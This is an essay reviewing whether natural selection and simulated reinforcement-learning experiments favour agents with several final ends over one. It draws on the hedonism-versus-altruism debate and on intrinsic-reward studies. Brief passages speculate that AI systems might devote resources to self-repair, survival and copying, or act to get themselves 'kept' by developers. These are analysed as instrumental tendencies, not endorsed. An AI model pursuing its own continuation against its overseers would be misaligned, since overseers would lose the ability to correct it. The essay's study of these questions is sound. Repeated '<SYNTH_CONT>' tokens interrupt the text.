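Drives such as hunger are proxies for fitness. They tended to go with fitness where selection shaped them, but they can diverge from it. Animals that pursue a proxy hard enough may harm their fitness, as people do when they overeat or take addictive drugs. Kurth-Nelson and colleagues argue that having a variety of goals is a central defence against this. In their view, each human goal is a different proxy for fitness, and the goals track fitness better in balance than when a person pursues one to excess. They describe the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, as a kind of parliament that settles conflicts between goals. In addiction and obsessive brooding, the system gets stuck on a single goal.

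Their commentary gives examples but no model of how much balance helps. A simple calculation suggests when balance would help. If four proxies each equal fitness plus a random error, and the errors are independent and similar in size, their average will typically have half the error of any one proxy. An animal that chose by the average would be harder to mislead. But if all four proxies go wrong together, perhaps because the environment has changed, averaging doesn't help.

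Someone can also use several guides while wanting only one thing. A doctor checks a patient's pulse, temperature and blood pressure because each can mislead, but she may care only about the patient's recovery. In addiction, a single bad proxy for reproductive success controls an animal's behaviour. An animal that wanted only descendants, and could foresee the drug's effects, would avoid it.

An agent with several ends also needs something to keep them in balance. Safron (2019), in *Multilevel Evolutionary Developmental Optimization (MEDO)*, describes an agent that picks oranges, gets better at picking good ones, comes to expect more from them, and so picks them more often. In theory it could end up wanting only oranges. Boredom counteracts this by making each extra orange less attractive than the last. Without boredom or a similar check, an agent that learns from its own rewards may go from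 having several ends to having one.

*Evolutionary Selection of Modular Decision Architectures* (Bisin and Iantchev, 2010) proposes a cause that doesn't depend on ignorance. It compares two kinds of brain, each with three modules. In the unitary kind, all the modules are connected, so any harmful mutation affects behaviour. In the modular kind, two modules each output an action, and a third selects the one closer to its own standard. If a mutation damages one of the first two modules, the other can still output the right action. The paper proves that the modular kind multiplies faster in the long run, even when the environment never changes. This result supports having redundant modules more than having several ends, since in a stable environment the first two modules do best when they output the same action. The advantage also depends on harmful mutations accumulating over generations, so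 it would matter less for an AI system that could check its code against a clean copy.

### Survival, growth and reproduction

People who expect AI systems to value self-preservation and the growth of their own abilities could find a closer parallel in the study of life histories, which asks how organisms divide limited resources between growing, maintaining their bodies and reproducing. Robson and Robalino use a related method. They compare types of individual by their fertility and mortality over a lifetime, and the type whose population grows fastest eventually dominates.

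An invented example shows how selection can favour maintenance. One type of animal puts all its energy into a single breeding season, produces ten young and dies. A second type uses some of its energy to maintain its body, so it produces only six young but has a 50 per cent chance of surviving to breed again. Suppose one in ten young of either type survives to breed the next year. Each parent of the first type then leaves 1.0 successors. Each parent of the second type leaves 0.6 young plus 0.5 for its own chance of survival, or 1.1 in total, so the second type spreads. If predators cut the adults' chance of survival to 30 per cent, that total falls to 0.9 and the first type spreads instead. Selection can even favour giving up survival after breeding entirely, as in Pacific salmon, which usually spawn once and die.

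Growth depends on timing in a similar way. If each animal in a line breeds at age one, leaves two offspring that survive to breed, and then dies, the line doubles every year. Rivals that spend an extra year growing and breed once, at age two, need more than four surviving offspring each to overtake it. If the early breeders leave only one survivor each, their numbers stay constant, and the late breeders need an average of just over one each to overtake them. Robson and Robalino similarly derive a preference for earlier rewards from population growth and the risk of death.

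These trade-offs don't depend on ignorance or a biological body. An AI system with a fixed supply of computing power would also have to divide it between repairing itself, improving itself and making copies. But plants allocate resources to roots, repair and seeds without wanting anything, and an agent with a single goal could choose a successful division as a means to that goal. Life-history theory therefore supports the prediction that successful agents will often devote resources to survival and growth, but it gives no separate reason to expect survival and growth to be final ends. It also predicts that agents will neglect either of them when doing so leaves more successors.

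### Does choosing between drives need a common scale?

An animal with several drives has only one body, so something must settle which drive it acts on. If the animal compares all its options on one scale of value, it may seem to have a single end after all. The philosopher Kim Sterelny has doubted that most creatures need such comparisons, and *The Descent of Preferences* (Spurrett, 2018) reports two reasons from his 2003 book. First, signals from inside the body are highly reliable because the parts of an organism share its interests, whereas other creatures may send false signals. Second, when signals are reliable, a fairly fixed hierarchy of drives is enough to determine what the animal does.

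Some animals switch between activities without comparing their values. Sea slugs would eat their own eggs, but while laying they release a hormone that suppresses feeding, so they don't need to estimate what the eggs are worth.

Spurrett replies that Sterelny underestimates how hard it is to keep track of the body's needs. Genes within one animal can have conflicting interests, and parasites may interfere with its signals. Even undistorted signals need interpretation. The human nose has about eight cold receptors for every warm one, the cheeks have about four, and the lips have almost no cold receptors. The brain must therefore combine very uneven signals to tell whether the body is too cold.

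He also objects that fixed hierarchies can make an animal give up a large gain for a small one. An animal that always put water before food would abandon a large meal for a mouthful of water it hardly needed. Spurrett defines preferences as internal states that rank the available actions by their expected value. They let an animal weigh a small gain of one kind against a large gain of another. They can also help it choose within one kind of activity, as herring gulls do when they favour certain eggs to sit on, and decide when to stop feeding and flee. Preferences can't measure value in calories or any other concrete quantity, because what the animal is short of keeps changing.

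Experiments on monkeys provide some evidence of such a scale in the brain. Experimenters trained the monkeys to choose between juice rewards by moving their eyes. Before each movement, activity in the neurons that control the eyes varied with the return the monkey could expect. Later work found that such neurons also respond to the value of social rewards. Some researchers conclude that orderly choice requires a common scale, but Spurrett defends only the weaker claim that preferences are one effective way to make choices orderly. In *The Priority of Preferences in the Evolution of Minds*, he adds that an organism could have preferences before it had anything like beliefs. His evidence is a type of learning program that adjusts the values it assigns to actions whenever a reward differs from the prediction, without building a model of the world.

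Spurrett and Sterelny disagree less than they appear to. Spurrett acknowledges that if Sterelny's drives reflect how strong each need is, they do much the same job as preferences. He also accepts that his argument, without qualification, would lead us to expect animals to rank all their options completely and consistently, which no organism does. Accurate comparison takes energy and time, so brains simplify. They register differences from a shifting baseline better than absolute amounts, and an animal may choose between feeding and resting before it compares any foods. An omnivore with an otherwise simple life might rank its foods in detail but use crude rules to switch between feeding and other activities.

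An agent can weigh its final ends on a common scale and still have several of them, as an agent that maximises √A + √B does. But the reason for having the scale threatens the biological analogy. If preferences are advantageous because they direct effort efficiently towards fitness, then the better they work, the more closely the animal behaves as if it wanted only fitness. On Spurrett's account, real animals fall well short of this because of the resources needed for accuracy and the accidents of evolution. Some of those resource demands might be much easier to meet for an artificial agent with plenty of computing power.

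### An agent that understood its own selection

In Samuelson and Swinkels's model, a fully informed agent would do best to want only descendants. This is a single goal, but a very particular one, so the result does not support the idea that selection would favour a goal like making paperclips. It does not rule out such a goal either, because the model compares agents that value success, eating or both, and does not include a patient paperclip maximiser.

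The condition of full information is also hard to meet. People have understood natural selection in outline since the nineteenth century, but they still can't predict how eating a particular meal will affect how many grandchildren they have. Similarly, an AI system might know exactly how its developers decide which versions to keep and still misjudge which actions would get it kept, especially in situations that neither it nor its predecessors had faced. A built-in taste for some intermediate good could help it in those situations if the taste developed in similar enough circumstances.

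Understanding selection perfectly would not change what the agent wanted. People who learned why evolution made sex pleasant did not stop using contraception. The models describe which ends would spread through a population over many generations, but an individual that understood this process would still have the usual reason to preserve its present goals.

An intelligent agent can also get much of the benefit of intermediate ends without having them, by using estimates it can revise. Chess players commonly count a queen as worth nine pawns because nobody can calculate every game to its end. They use this value in most of their decisions, but a good player will give up the queen when she sees a forced win. An animal with an inherited love of sugar can't drop it so easily when sugar starts to harm its health. Selection should favour the fixed taste over the revisable estimate where an agent's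 own revisions tend to be less reliable than the record of what worked for its ancestors. This is more likely for a hungry animal than for a system that can study that record.

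## Is a creature with several ultimate motives more reliable than one with a single motive?

An animal that values something for itself will go on pursuing it even if it stops believing it leads to anything else. In *Unto Others* (1998), the philosopher Elliott Sober and the biologist David Sloan Wilson use this point to argue that natural selection is unlikely to have made humans pure hedonists, whose only final ends are their own pleasure and the absence of pain. They think people probably have several final ends, including the welfare of others, a view they call motivational pluralism.

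### A parent whose child needs help

Sober and Wilson's test case is parental care. Stich (2006), in *Evolution, altruism and cognitive architecture*, sets out their argument in more detail than they do. He rejects it but thinks they chose the case wisely. Biologists call behaviour altruistic when it lowers an organism's inclusive fitness (roughly, the number of copies of its genes in later generations) and raises another's. They disagree about whether such behaviour can evolve. Psychological altruism is acting from an ultimate desire for someone else's well-being. A mother who feeds her child for the child's sake is a psychological altruist but not a biological one, because feeding the child spreads her own genes. Selection clearly favours parental care, so the only open question is which desires produce it.

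Stich treats practical reasoning as a causal process in which a desire and a belief together produce a new, instrumental desire. He describes three parents:

- **Direct concern.** The parent sees that her child needs help and works out which action would help most. She has a final desire to do whatever helps her child most, so she takes that action.
- **Future pain.** The parent's only final desire is for as much pleasure and as little pain as possible. She believes that she will feel bad later unless she does what helps most. This gives her an instrumental desire to help, and she then reasons as the first parent does.
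- **Current pain.** This parent is also a hedonist. Her belief that the child needs help makes her feel bad now. She recognises the feeling and its cause, and believes that helping will stop it, so she wants to help.

Sober and Wilson also consider a fourth parent, who has both direct concern and a hedonistic motive. They compare the designs on availability (whether a design existed among our ancestors for selection to favour), the energy needed to build and run it, and reliability (how dependably it leads parents to look after their children). They see no difference in availability or energy, because all the parents use the same equipment of beliefs and desires. As Garson (2016) observes in *Two Types of Psychological Hedonism*, thinking "you eat ice cream" should take no more effort than thinking "I eat ice cream". The choice between the designs therefore depends on reliability.

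The parent with direct concern and the hedonist each have only one final end, so if she is more reliable, that shows the advantage of one end over another. Only the comparison with the fourth parent tests whether two ends are better than one. Having several ends does not require altruism, since a completely selfish person might want survival, wealth and prestige, each for its own sake. Sober and Wilson concentrate on hedonism because they consider it the hardest form of egoism to refute.

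### Where the hedonist's chain can break

Two of Sober and Wilson's arguments concern the link between the parent's belief that her child is in trouble and the pain she feels as a result. The link will sometimes fail, and she will feel nothing. It must also produce feelings of the right strength, which they think would take "tricky engineering". The hedonist will choose chocolate ice cream or a massage over helping her child unless seeing the child thrive gives her more pleasure.

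Stich replies that selection has solved the same problem elsewhere. A tiger on the path has to cause far more fear than the thought of stubbing a toe while running away. Selection could have given us a final desire to protect ourselves whenever we believe we are in danger, but it gave us fear. He also reports the philosopher Edouard Machery's point that the parent with direct concern needs careful tuning as well, because she will have other final desires and the one for her child must usually win. The same applies to any agent with several ends. Finally, neither argument affects the future-pain parent, who acts on a belief about how she will feel and doesn't need to feel distress now.

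Stich takes their argument from learning more seriously. Suppose a hedonist helps her child and feels no better. If she learns from experience, she will be less inclined to help next time. She might conclude only that she chose the wrong way to help, which would do no harm. But she might instead stop believing that helping relieves her distress, and then she would no longer care for the child, except by accident. Misleading evidence or a mistaken theory could also make her give up that belief, whereas direct concern for the child does not depend on it.

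Stich answers that the link need not be an ordinary belief, which a person can revise in light of almost anything else she believes. The mind also seems to contain belief-like states that other beliefs barely affect, which he calls sub-doxastic. In Noam Chomsky's theory of language, for example, people follow internal rules of grammar when they speak, even if their opinions about those rules are completely wrong. The psychologists Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke hold that children keep their inborn assumptions about objects even after learning theories that contradict them. If a parent's assumption that helping will relieve her distress is equally fixed, she will keep it even when helping doesn't relieve her distress. She is still a hedonist, because she wants to help only as a means, but Stich argues that she is as reliable as the parent with direct concern.

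Fixing that one assumption may not be enough. A current-pain parent who is certain that helping would end her distress might discover that drinking alcohol or walking out of earshot ends it sooner. The future-pain parent is less likely to abandon helping in this way, because her fixed assumption is that she will feel bad unless she helps. But even she might accept the bad feeling in exchange for a greater pleasure.

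Garson instead suspects that fixed assumptions narrow the gap in reliability without closing it, because the hedonist still has more parts that can fail. She needs a final desire for pleasure, a fixed assumption and an instrumental desire to help, while the other parent needs only a final desire to help. A mutation could prevent the assumption from developing. Garson adds that even a very small difference in fitness can matter over a long time. For example, if direct concern succeeded 99.1 per cent of the time and hedonism 99.0 per cent, and nothing else differed, direct concern would spread from 1 per cent of a large population to 99 per cent in about 9,000 generations.

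Counting parts is a rough guide, however. If a system of pleasure and pain already controlled much of our ancestors' behaviour, connecting child care to it might have been a smaller change than adding a new final desire. Hedonism would then have had an advantage in availability. Garson accepts that selection does not always reach the best design. He treats the argument as strong but defeasible evidence, to be combined with evidence from neuroscience and psychology.

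### Two routes to the same action

Sober and Wilson argue that having more than one end can be better because two control mechanisms are often better than one. If direct concern and distress each lead a parent to help, and work at least partly independently, a parent with both is more likely to help than a parent with only one. They compare this with the backup systems that engineers build into spacecraft.

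Suppose a parent has two routes to helping her child, and each succeeds 90 per cent of the time. If the routes fail independently, both fail 1 per cent of the time (0.1 × 0.1), so she helps 99 per cent of the time. If they always fail together, she helps only 90 per cent of the time. Now suppose both routes depend on her noticing the child's need, which she does 96 per cent of the time, and that each then works in 15 cases out of 16, independently of the other. Each route alone still succeeds 90 per cent of the time (0.96 × 15/16), but with both she helps only 95.6 per cent of the time.

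If a parent has fewer offspring because she must build and maintain the second route, selection favours it only when the gain in reliability outweighs that loss. The last column gives the point at which the gain and loss are equal.

| How the two routes fail | Success with both | Largest cost worth paying (share of offspring) |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 99.0% | 9.1% |
| Partly together | 95.6% | 5.9% |
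| Always together | 90.0% | 0% |

The parent's two routes both begin with the belief that the child needs help, so neither works if the child is ill without showing it. Both also use the same belief about what would help. A parent who thinks that bleeding cures a fever will have her child bled whether she acts from love or from distress. The second motive protects the child only against failures that occur between these two beliefs, as when the parent feels no distress or her concern is too weak. But exhaustion might weaken both motives at once. The parent therefore resembles the intermediate case, and could be close to the bottom row if most failures come from mistaken beliefs.

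Stich agrees that a well-designed backup usually improves reliability, but objects that Sober and Wilson never show that its benefits would outweigh its drawbacks. Engineers often leave crucial systems without backups, as the loss of the space shuttle Columbia showed. Selection has also left people with only one heart and one liver. Without an estimate of the drawbacks, he concludes, the argument doesn't show that selection would favour the parent with two motives over either the hedonist or the parent with direct concern alone.

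A second motive can also cause mistakes. If each motive independently prompts a parent to intervene on 5 per cent of the occasions when the child needs nothing, together they do so on almost 10 per cent. The motives can conflict too. A parent may put off a vaccination because she can't bear to hear her child cry, even though her direct concern for the child is a reason to go ahead. Sober and Wilson allow for this by requiring that the two motives do not "hopelessly confound each other".

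As with Bisin and Iantchev's modular brains, redundancy doesn't require different ends. Different ends add protection only if they tend to fail in different circumstances. Distress might move a parent too tired to think about her child's interests, while direct concern might move one too numb to feel distress. The argument for several ends therefore depends on how often such failures coincide, and the redundancy argument includes no measurements of this.

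### Could selection tell the two parents apart?

Sober and Wilson turned to evolution because they thought psychological experiments could not settle whether egoism is true. The psychologist Daniel Batson had found that people who feel strong empathy for someone in need often help even when they could easily escape the unpleasant situation. Sober and Wilson reply that these people may help to avoid feeling guilty afterwards. A defender of egoism can always suggest another inner reward of this kind.

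Brunero (2002), in *Evolution, Altruism and “Internal Reward” Explanations*, turns this reply against Sober and Wilson's own argument. He imagines a parent who, like the parent with direct concern, wants to do whatever she believes is best for her children, but who has this desire only because it brings her inner rewards. The two parents behave identically, and selection acts only on behaviour, so it can't favour one over the other. Sober and Wilson could answer that the parents would behave differently in some situations. Brunero replies that psychologists could then presumably look for the difference, and experiments might settle the question after all.

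Harman (2000), in *Can evolutionary theory provide evidence against psychological hedonism?*, states the difficulty in general terms. To show that no psychological evidence could refute hedonism, Sober and Wilson would need a procedure for turning any account of a person's motives into a hedonistic one. But that procedure would also produce a hedonistic version of whatever motives they think selection favoured. Their case that experiments can't refute hedonism therefore weakens their case that evolution can. Schulz (2013), in *Altruism, Egoism, or Neither?*, likewise says the debate is at an impasse because egoistic minds can evolve to behave as altruistic ones do.

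Selection can respond to differences in reliability that are too small for any practical experiment to detect. Psychologists would need roughly 150,000 people in each group to distinguish success rates of 99.0 and 99.1 per cent with reasonable confidence. Sober and Wilson could therefore hold that the two parents differ slightly in reliability even if no experiment could show it. But they would need independent grounds for this, such as Garson's count of the parts that can fail. They would also have to deny that the egoist can redescribe every altruistic parent as a hedonist who behaves identically in all circumstances.

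### Why a desire lasts

Brunero also doubts that inner rewards make someone an egoist. In one of his examples, Alice wants her father to be healthy as a means to making her mother happy. Barry also wants his father to be healthy, and having this desire gives him a warm feeling. But he need not have any belief about that feeling, and he isn't using his father's health to get it. The feeling may help explain why Barry has the desire without being what he wants.

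A defender of egoism could add that Barry also wants his concern for his father to serve his own comfort. Brunero objects that, under the definitions in this debate, any desire about one's own desires counts as a desire about oneself. If such desires determined a person's real motives, altruism would be impossible by definition, and neither experiments nor evolutionary theory could provide evidence for or against it.

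Garson develops a similar distinction into two kinds of hedonism. According to inferential hedonism, people have only one kind of final end, pleasure, and want other things only because they believe those things will bring it. According to reinforcement hedonism, people can have many kinds of final desires, for anything at all, but a final desire lasts only if it is in fact associated with pleasure. Merely thinking about the desired thing can provide that pleasure, so a monk who enjoys thinking about sex may desire it all his life without ever having it.

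Garson draws his evidence from the neuroscientist Anthony Dickinson, who let a rat drink sugar water and made it feel sick a few hours later. The rat sought out sugar water again, but it felt sick as soon as it tasted the water and quickly lost the desire to drink it. Dickinson's interpretation is that the unpleasant feeling changed how much the rat valued sugar water, even though pleasure had not been its goal. Garson concedes that an inferential hedonist could also explain the result. He relies on Sober and Wilson's argument against that theory, and he has no proof that only pleasure sustains final desires.

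He says that their argument does not straightforwardly refute reinforcement hedonism, because it assumes that the rival designs need the same mental equipment and so use similar amounts of energy. Different ways of strengthening and weakening desires would need different equipment, and nobody knows how much energy each would use. But reinforcement hedonism has its own problem with reliability. A parent whose final desire to care for her baby fades after months of misery and broken sleep may neglect the baby, just as a disappointed hedonist would. A final desire is protected against changes in belief, but other things can still weaken it.

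Desires can also outlast the reasons for them. Stich (2016), in *Why there might not be an evolutionary explanation for psychological altruism*, imagines a teenager who runs every day because he wants to join the Olympic team. He realises that he will never be fast enough, but he still wants to run every day, even though he no longer thinks it serves any other purpose, so running has become an end in itself. Stich expects many such cases unless the mind keeps careful track of the beliefs behind each desire and deletes the desire when those beliefs change. An agent with a single goal could therefore acquire several without any selection for having several. An artificial agent could prevent this by tracking its desires in the way Stich describes.

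He also discusses the philosopher Chandra Sripada's proposal that selection gave people a mechanism for acquiring final desires to follow local norms, because norms help groups coordinate. If so, evolution would explain why people can gain new final ends, but many of the particular ends they have would come from local history.

### What carries over to other ends

The argument against the hedonist is strongest where a vital task depends on a belief that could easily be false. Helping a child often fails to bring pleasure, and a clever hedonist may discover this, and find easier ways to feel good, sooner than a dull one. Not all single-goal agents have this weakness. A paperclip maximiser's belief that it must survive to make paperclips is usually true, and learning more about the world would normally confirm it. Sober and Wilson's reasoning therefore gives little support to the idea that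 such an agent would do better if it also valued survival for its own sake, unless the agent reasons badly.

The same reasoning could favour several final ends in creatures with limited understanding, added one task at a time. Each new end would make Machery's problem harder, because the parent would have more desires to keep in proportion.

Stability matters for the desire to help, as it does for inherited tastes in food. Piccinini and Schulz, in *The Evolution of Psychological Altruism*, argue that a final desire to help others at least partly for those others' sake is adaptive when the desire is reliable across generations and so need not be learned. Infants, for example, need food in every generation. When an individual can usefully learn the desire to help, Piccinini and Schulz expect a final desire to help for the helper's own sake. Helping neighbours may be such a case, because which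 neighbours are worth helping can change within a lifetime.

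## Do simulated agents do better with several drives?

In a simulation, researchers can give otherwise identical agents different ends and measure how well each one does. Most of the relevant experiments use reinforcement learning, in which a program acts, receives a number called a reward, and gradually learns to act in ways that bring more of it. The designers decide which events produce reward, and the program learns from experience to value other events that tend to lead to it. In agents this simple, the rewarded events serve as final ends, and the events they learn to value as instrumental ends.

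### Two nested searches

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, asked which rewards an agent should have if we judge it by something else, such as how often it eats. Their method has two loops. In the inner loop, an agent starts life knowing nothing about its world and learns from whatever reward function it has. In the outer loop, a program measures the agent's fitness over its whole life, averages this over many lives in different worlds, and moves on to the next reward function. The best reward function is

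r* = argmax E[F(h)],

which means the function r with the highest average fitness. Here h is the history of a life lived with r, and F(h) is the fitness of that life. The agent never receives F itself.

The outer loop stands in for natural selection, although in their experiments it tried every reward function on a long list. The list always included functions that reward only what fitness counts, so the winner could not do worse than those, and the researchers wanted to know whether any other function would do better. They scored each function at the learning settings that suited it best, so that a poor choice of settings would not decide the result. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a design closer to nature, with no central scoring. Simulated animals inherit reward functions from their parents, and their births and deaths depend on their age and energy.

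### A reward for water

In one experiment by Singh and colleagues, an agent lives on a six-by-six grid divided by walls into four rooms. Food is always available in one corner and water in another, and the corners vary from one life to the next. Eating relieves the agent's hunger for one step and raises its fitness by one. Drinking adds nothing to fitness, but a thirsty agent can't eat, and after a drink its thirst returns with probability 0.1 at each step. If the food is ten steps from the water, the agent arrives still able to eat only about 35 per cent of the time.

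Each agent lived for 75,000 steps. The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a value between −1 and 1 to the four combinations of hunger and thirst. This one produced the highest fitness:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The top row matters most, because the agents spent nearly all their time hungry. A hungry agent loses an extra 0.04 per step if it is also thirsty. Every function that beat the best food-only function penalized thirst, and the best penalty was 0.04. Only a narrow range of penalties helped. Some functions rewarded not being thirsty so much that the agents drank plenty but ate too rarely. Machery's point about parental concern applies here too, since an extra end helps only if it has the right strength.

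An agent that cares only about food can also learn to drink as a means of getting food. With unlimited time in an unchanging world, its learning method would eventually find the best behaviour. But it can begin to connect drinking with eating only after it has drunk, crossed the grid before its thirst returns, and eaten. The agent that also dislikes thirst gets useful feedback as soon as it drinks. This second end helps it learn sooner, which matters because its lifetime is limited.

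Reward functions can differ without giving agents different ends. Food-only functions that gave a hungry agent a reward of zero did very badly, while the best ones gave it a small negative one. Singh and colleagues suggest that negative rewards help because they make untried actions look better than familiar ones, so the agent explores more. The thirst penalty is better evidence for a second end because it improved on the best food-only function, which already had this advantage.

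### Play and curiosity

In another experiment, food was hidden in two boxes. The agent had to open a closed box and eat in the next step, before the food escaped. In one version, the boxes stayed empty for the first 10,000 steps of a 20,000-step life. The best of 54,000 reward functions gave a hungry agent 0.04 more reward when it had just opened a box than at other times. Agents with this reward spent the first half of their lives opening empty boxes. When food appeared, they ate at a nearly steady rate from the start, whereas agents with the best food-only reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food. Although the reward was only for opening boxes, it led the agents to learn a skill before they had any use for it.

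In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues added an experiment with a much larger effect. A simulated bird hunts for worms on a grid of three dead-end corridors. After it eats a worm, another appears at the end of one of the other two corridors, and the bird can't see it until it gets there. The bird plans using a model of its world learned from experience, but the model doesn't track where the bird has already looked. The researchers combined a reward for eating with a novelty reward of 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place.

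Over 10,000 steps, birds rewarded only for eating caught an average of 1.1 worms. They got stuck because their model predicted food where they had found it before. Birds that moved at random caught 60.5, and birds with the best combination of rewards caught 408.7. Selection for eating had therefore favoured a combination that gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating only 0.147. With these weights, an action that the bird had not taken for 100 steps brought more than six times as much reward as a worm.

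### What happens when agents have fewer limits?

Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, argue that such rewards help by making up for an agent's limits. They tested this on a version of the worm grid where the bird can see the worm and never has to look more than eight steps ahead to find a way to eat. They gave birds planning depths from 0 to 9 and searched for the best rewards at each depth. With no planning, a bird acts at random whatever its rewards. With a depth of 8 or more, birds that cared only about food already behaved perfectly, so no other reward could improve on theirs. At depths in between, a reward for novelty helped, in some cases at least as much as planning two steps further ahead.

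Better memory has a similar effect. When the worm was hidden again and lives lasted 200,000 steps, birds with the best combination of rewards ate 74.5 worms per 1,000 steps. A bird that kept track of which corridors it had searched and planned accordingly ate 115.3 without any reward for novelty.

An agent may also benefit from a drive to avoid situations it doesn't understand. In a further test, the middle of the grid contained a dark room where the bird couldn't tell its two possible positions apart. Birds that cared only about food kept going in and out of the same side of the room, and ate 13.8 worms per 1,000 steps. The best rewards combined eating with a preference for untried actions and a strong aversion to places where the bird's predictions often failed. Birds with these rewards took the longer route around the room and ate 89.5. In a different world, where a giant fan blew the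 bird away from the food, the same rewards led to 78.2 worms, compared with 80.6 for rewards chosen for that world and 33.5 for food alone. So the extra ends helped in both worlds, although both are tiny and the same mistake reduces how much the bird eats in each.

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits would gain nothing from having goals other than the one its designers measure. This is hard to deny, because they define such an agent as one that follows the best possible rule for choosing an action based on everything it has observed.

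How much additional rewards would help a more capable AI system depends on the size of its problems as well as its abilities. Eight steps of foresight is enough on a grid of nine squares, but no system could plan a company's next ten years move by move. If the tasks people give AI systems grow as fast as the systems' abilities, the systems will stay in the middle range, where additional rewards help most. But a system that understood its own weaknesses could adopt curiosity as a policy and drop it when it stopped being useful. The experiments did not include an agent that could reason about itself this way.

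Singh and colleagues consider shaping rewards, which work as temporary hints. These can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best. Their influence wears off as the agent learns, so they resemble an estimate that the agent can revise. Singh and colleagues argue that such hints would sometimes be too weak. A temporary reward for opening boxes might wear off before any food appeared. On the worm grid, the bird's model remains misleading, so only a lasting reward for novelty will keep it searching.

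### One learner or four?

The agents in these experiments each had a single learner, even when they had more than one end. In *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) asked whether an agent with several needs does better with a separate learner for each. Their agents lived on a grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. Each agent had four internal levels, such as stores of food and water, which started at 0.5 and had a target of 5. Each level fell by 0.004 per step and rose when the agent moved to a place with the matching resource.

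One type of agent was a single neural network with one reward, for reducing the combined shortfall across all four needs. The other had four networks, each learning from one need. Each of the four rated every possible move, and the agent made the move with the highest total. For example, if the food network rates north, east and south at 5, 4 and 0, and the water network rates them at 0, 4 and 5, the agent goes east, which neither network would have chosen on its own. Both types of agent received the same inputs and had about 1.09 million adjustable parameters.

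The researchers measured how far, on average, the levels were from their targets in the second half of a 30,000-step life. The single network needed a long initial period of random moves to do well. The four networks did as well as the best single networks, or better, with almost no such period. Dulberg and colleagues explain that when one network pursues its own need, it takes the agent to places the other networks would not have chosen, so they learn about those places too.

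In another test, with 50 agents of each type, the researchers froze one level at 20 halfway through the agents' lives, a higher value than any agent had encountered. Agents with four networks kept the other three levels steady, while those with a single network let them drift and did not clearly recover. The group's fuller study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports similar advantages in changing environments and as the number of needs increases.

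These results do not compare agents with one end to agents with several. Both types of agent had the same four ends, since the single network's reward also depended on all four levels. The measure of success was how well the agents met those four needs, so an agent that cared about only one would have failed by definition. The experiments therefore provide evidence that dividing up the learning helps agents that already have several ends.

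The way the single network's reward combined the needs may also explain part of its trouble. The combined shortfall was √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + d₃⁴ + d₄⁴), where each d is a level's distance from its target. For one need alone this equals d², so when a level moves from 2 units below its target to 1 unit below, the network responsible for it gets a reward of 4 − 1 = 3. The single network gets the same reward if all the other needs are met. But if another level is stuck 15 units above its target, the single network gets only about 0.03 for the same improvement, a signal so small that the network's own errors could easily hide it. Adding the four squares instead would have kept the single network's reward at 3.

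Both types of agent were also very short-sighted. The researchers chose the degree of foresight that suited the single network best, which made a reward ten steps away count for about a thousandth of its value. Having a separate network for each need might help less in agents that could plan a route between the four resources.

Separate learners can be useful even when they all serve the same end. *An Arbitration Control for an Ensemble of Diversified DQN variants* (2025) discusses agents that keep several estimates of how valuable each action is, and train each estimate on a different sample of experience. These groups of estimates help an agent adapt to new situations without losing what it has already learned. The number of ends and the number of learners can therefore vary independently:

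| | One learner | Several learners |
|---|---|---|
| One end | Food-only agents of Singh and colleagues | Groups of estimates trained on one reward |
| Several ends | Agents that also avoid thirst; the single network of Dulberg and colleagues | The four networks of Dulberg and colleagues |

A direct test would put all four designs in the same world and judge them by something none of them pursued for its own sake, such as how many copies each left.

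Other experiments on bodily needs change the reward. According to *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024), Yoshida and colleagues found that a simple reward for capturing food did not teach an agent to keep its body in balance. This supports giving such an agent targets for its internal levels, but even an agent with only one internal level would need a target. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of this field, describes the work on multiple selves, in which independent sub-agents compete over which action to take, as an extension of the same approach.

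### Is a single number enough?

In *Reward is Enough* (2021), David Silver, Satinder Singh, Doina Precup and Richard Sutton argue that maximising a reward expressed as a single number is enough to produce every ability we associate with intelligence, including perception, language and social skill. In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2022), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues reply that an intelligent agent should receive a separate number for each objective. They accept that a single number could be enough for an agent to acquire knowledge or learn by imitation, but doubt that it could account for the full range of human language, since a speaker may want both to persuade someone and to keep their trust.

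Silver and colleagues point out that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that an agent using fixed weights will never choose some good compromises. Suppose an agent must choose between 10 units of A, 10 units of B, and 4 units of each. With any weights that add up to 1, at least one of the first two options scores 5 or more, while the compromise scores only 4. But the compromise can win if the single number allows for diminishing returns. For example, √A + √B is 4 for the compromise and about 3.2 for each of the other options. If an agent using this formula collects A and B gradually, it has to keep track of how much of each it already has, as the agents with bodily needs do.

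A strict order of priority is a harder case. An agent might put safety first and consider speed only to choose between equally safe options. Vamplew and colleagues note that no single number can represent such an ordering, which is true when safety and speed can vary continuously. If each has only whole-number scores from 0 to 10, 11 × safety + speed gives the right order, because one point of safety outweighs any difference in speed.

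Vamplew and colleagues also argue against scalar reward by noting that evolution has a single measure of success, while animals have many drives. The experiments by Singh and colleagues contain the same contrast, yet each agent maximised a single number, so the contrast does not count against scalar reward.

Having several objectives can also make a group of agents less predictable. In standard game theory, games in which each player has one objective always have at least one Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies that no player could improve on by changing only its own. Vamplew and colleagues report that games between players with several objectives may have none. They use this to show that single-objective and multi-objective problems differ fundamentally, but the result gives no reason to expect selection to favour players with several objectives.

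Their most practical argument is that an agent with several drives can adapt faster when circumstances change. Suppose a self-driving car learns from one reward that combines travel time, comfort, safety and fuel consumption. If the price of fuel rises sharply, its designers have to change the reward and the car has to learn again. A car that had learned about each factor separately could give fuel more weight and change its driving at once. However, a taxi company that cared only about profit would also want its cars to learn this way, because separate information about fuel and time is useful even to an agent that treats both as means to a single end.

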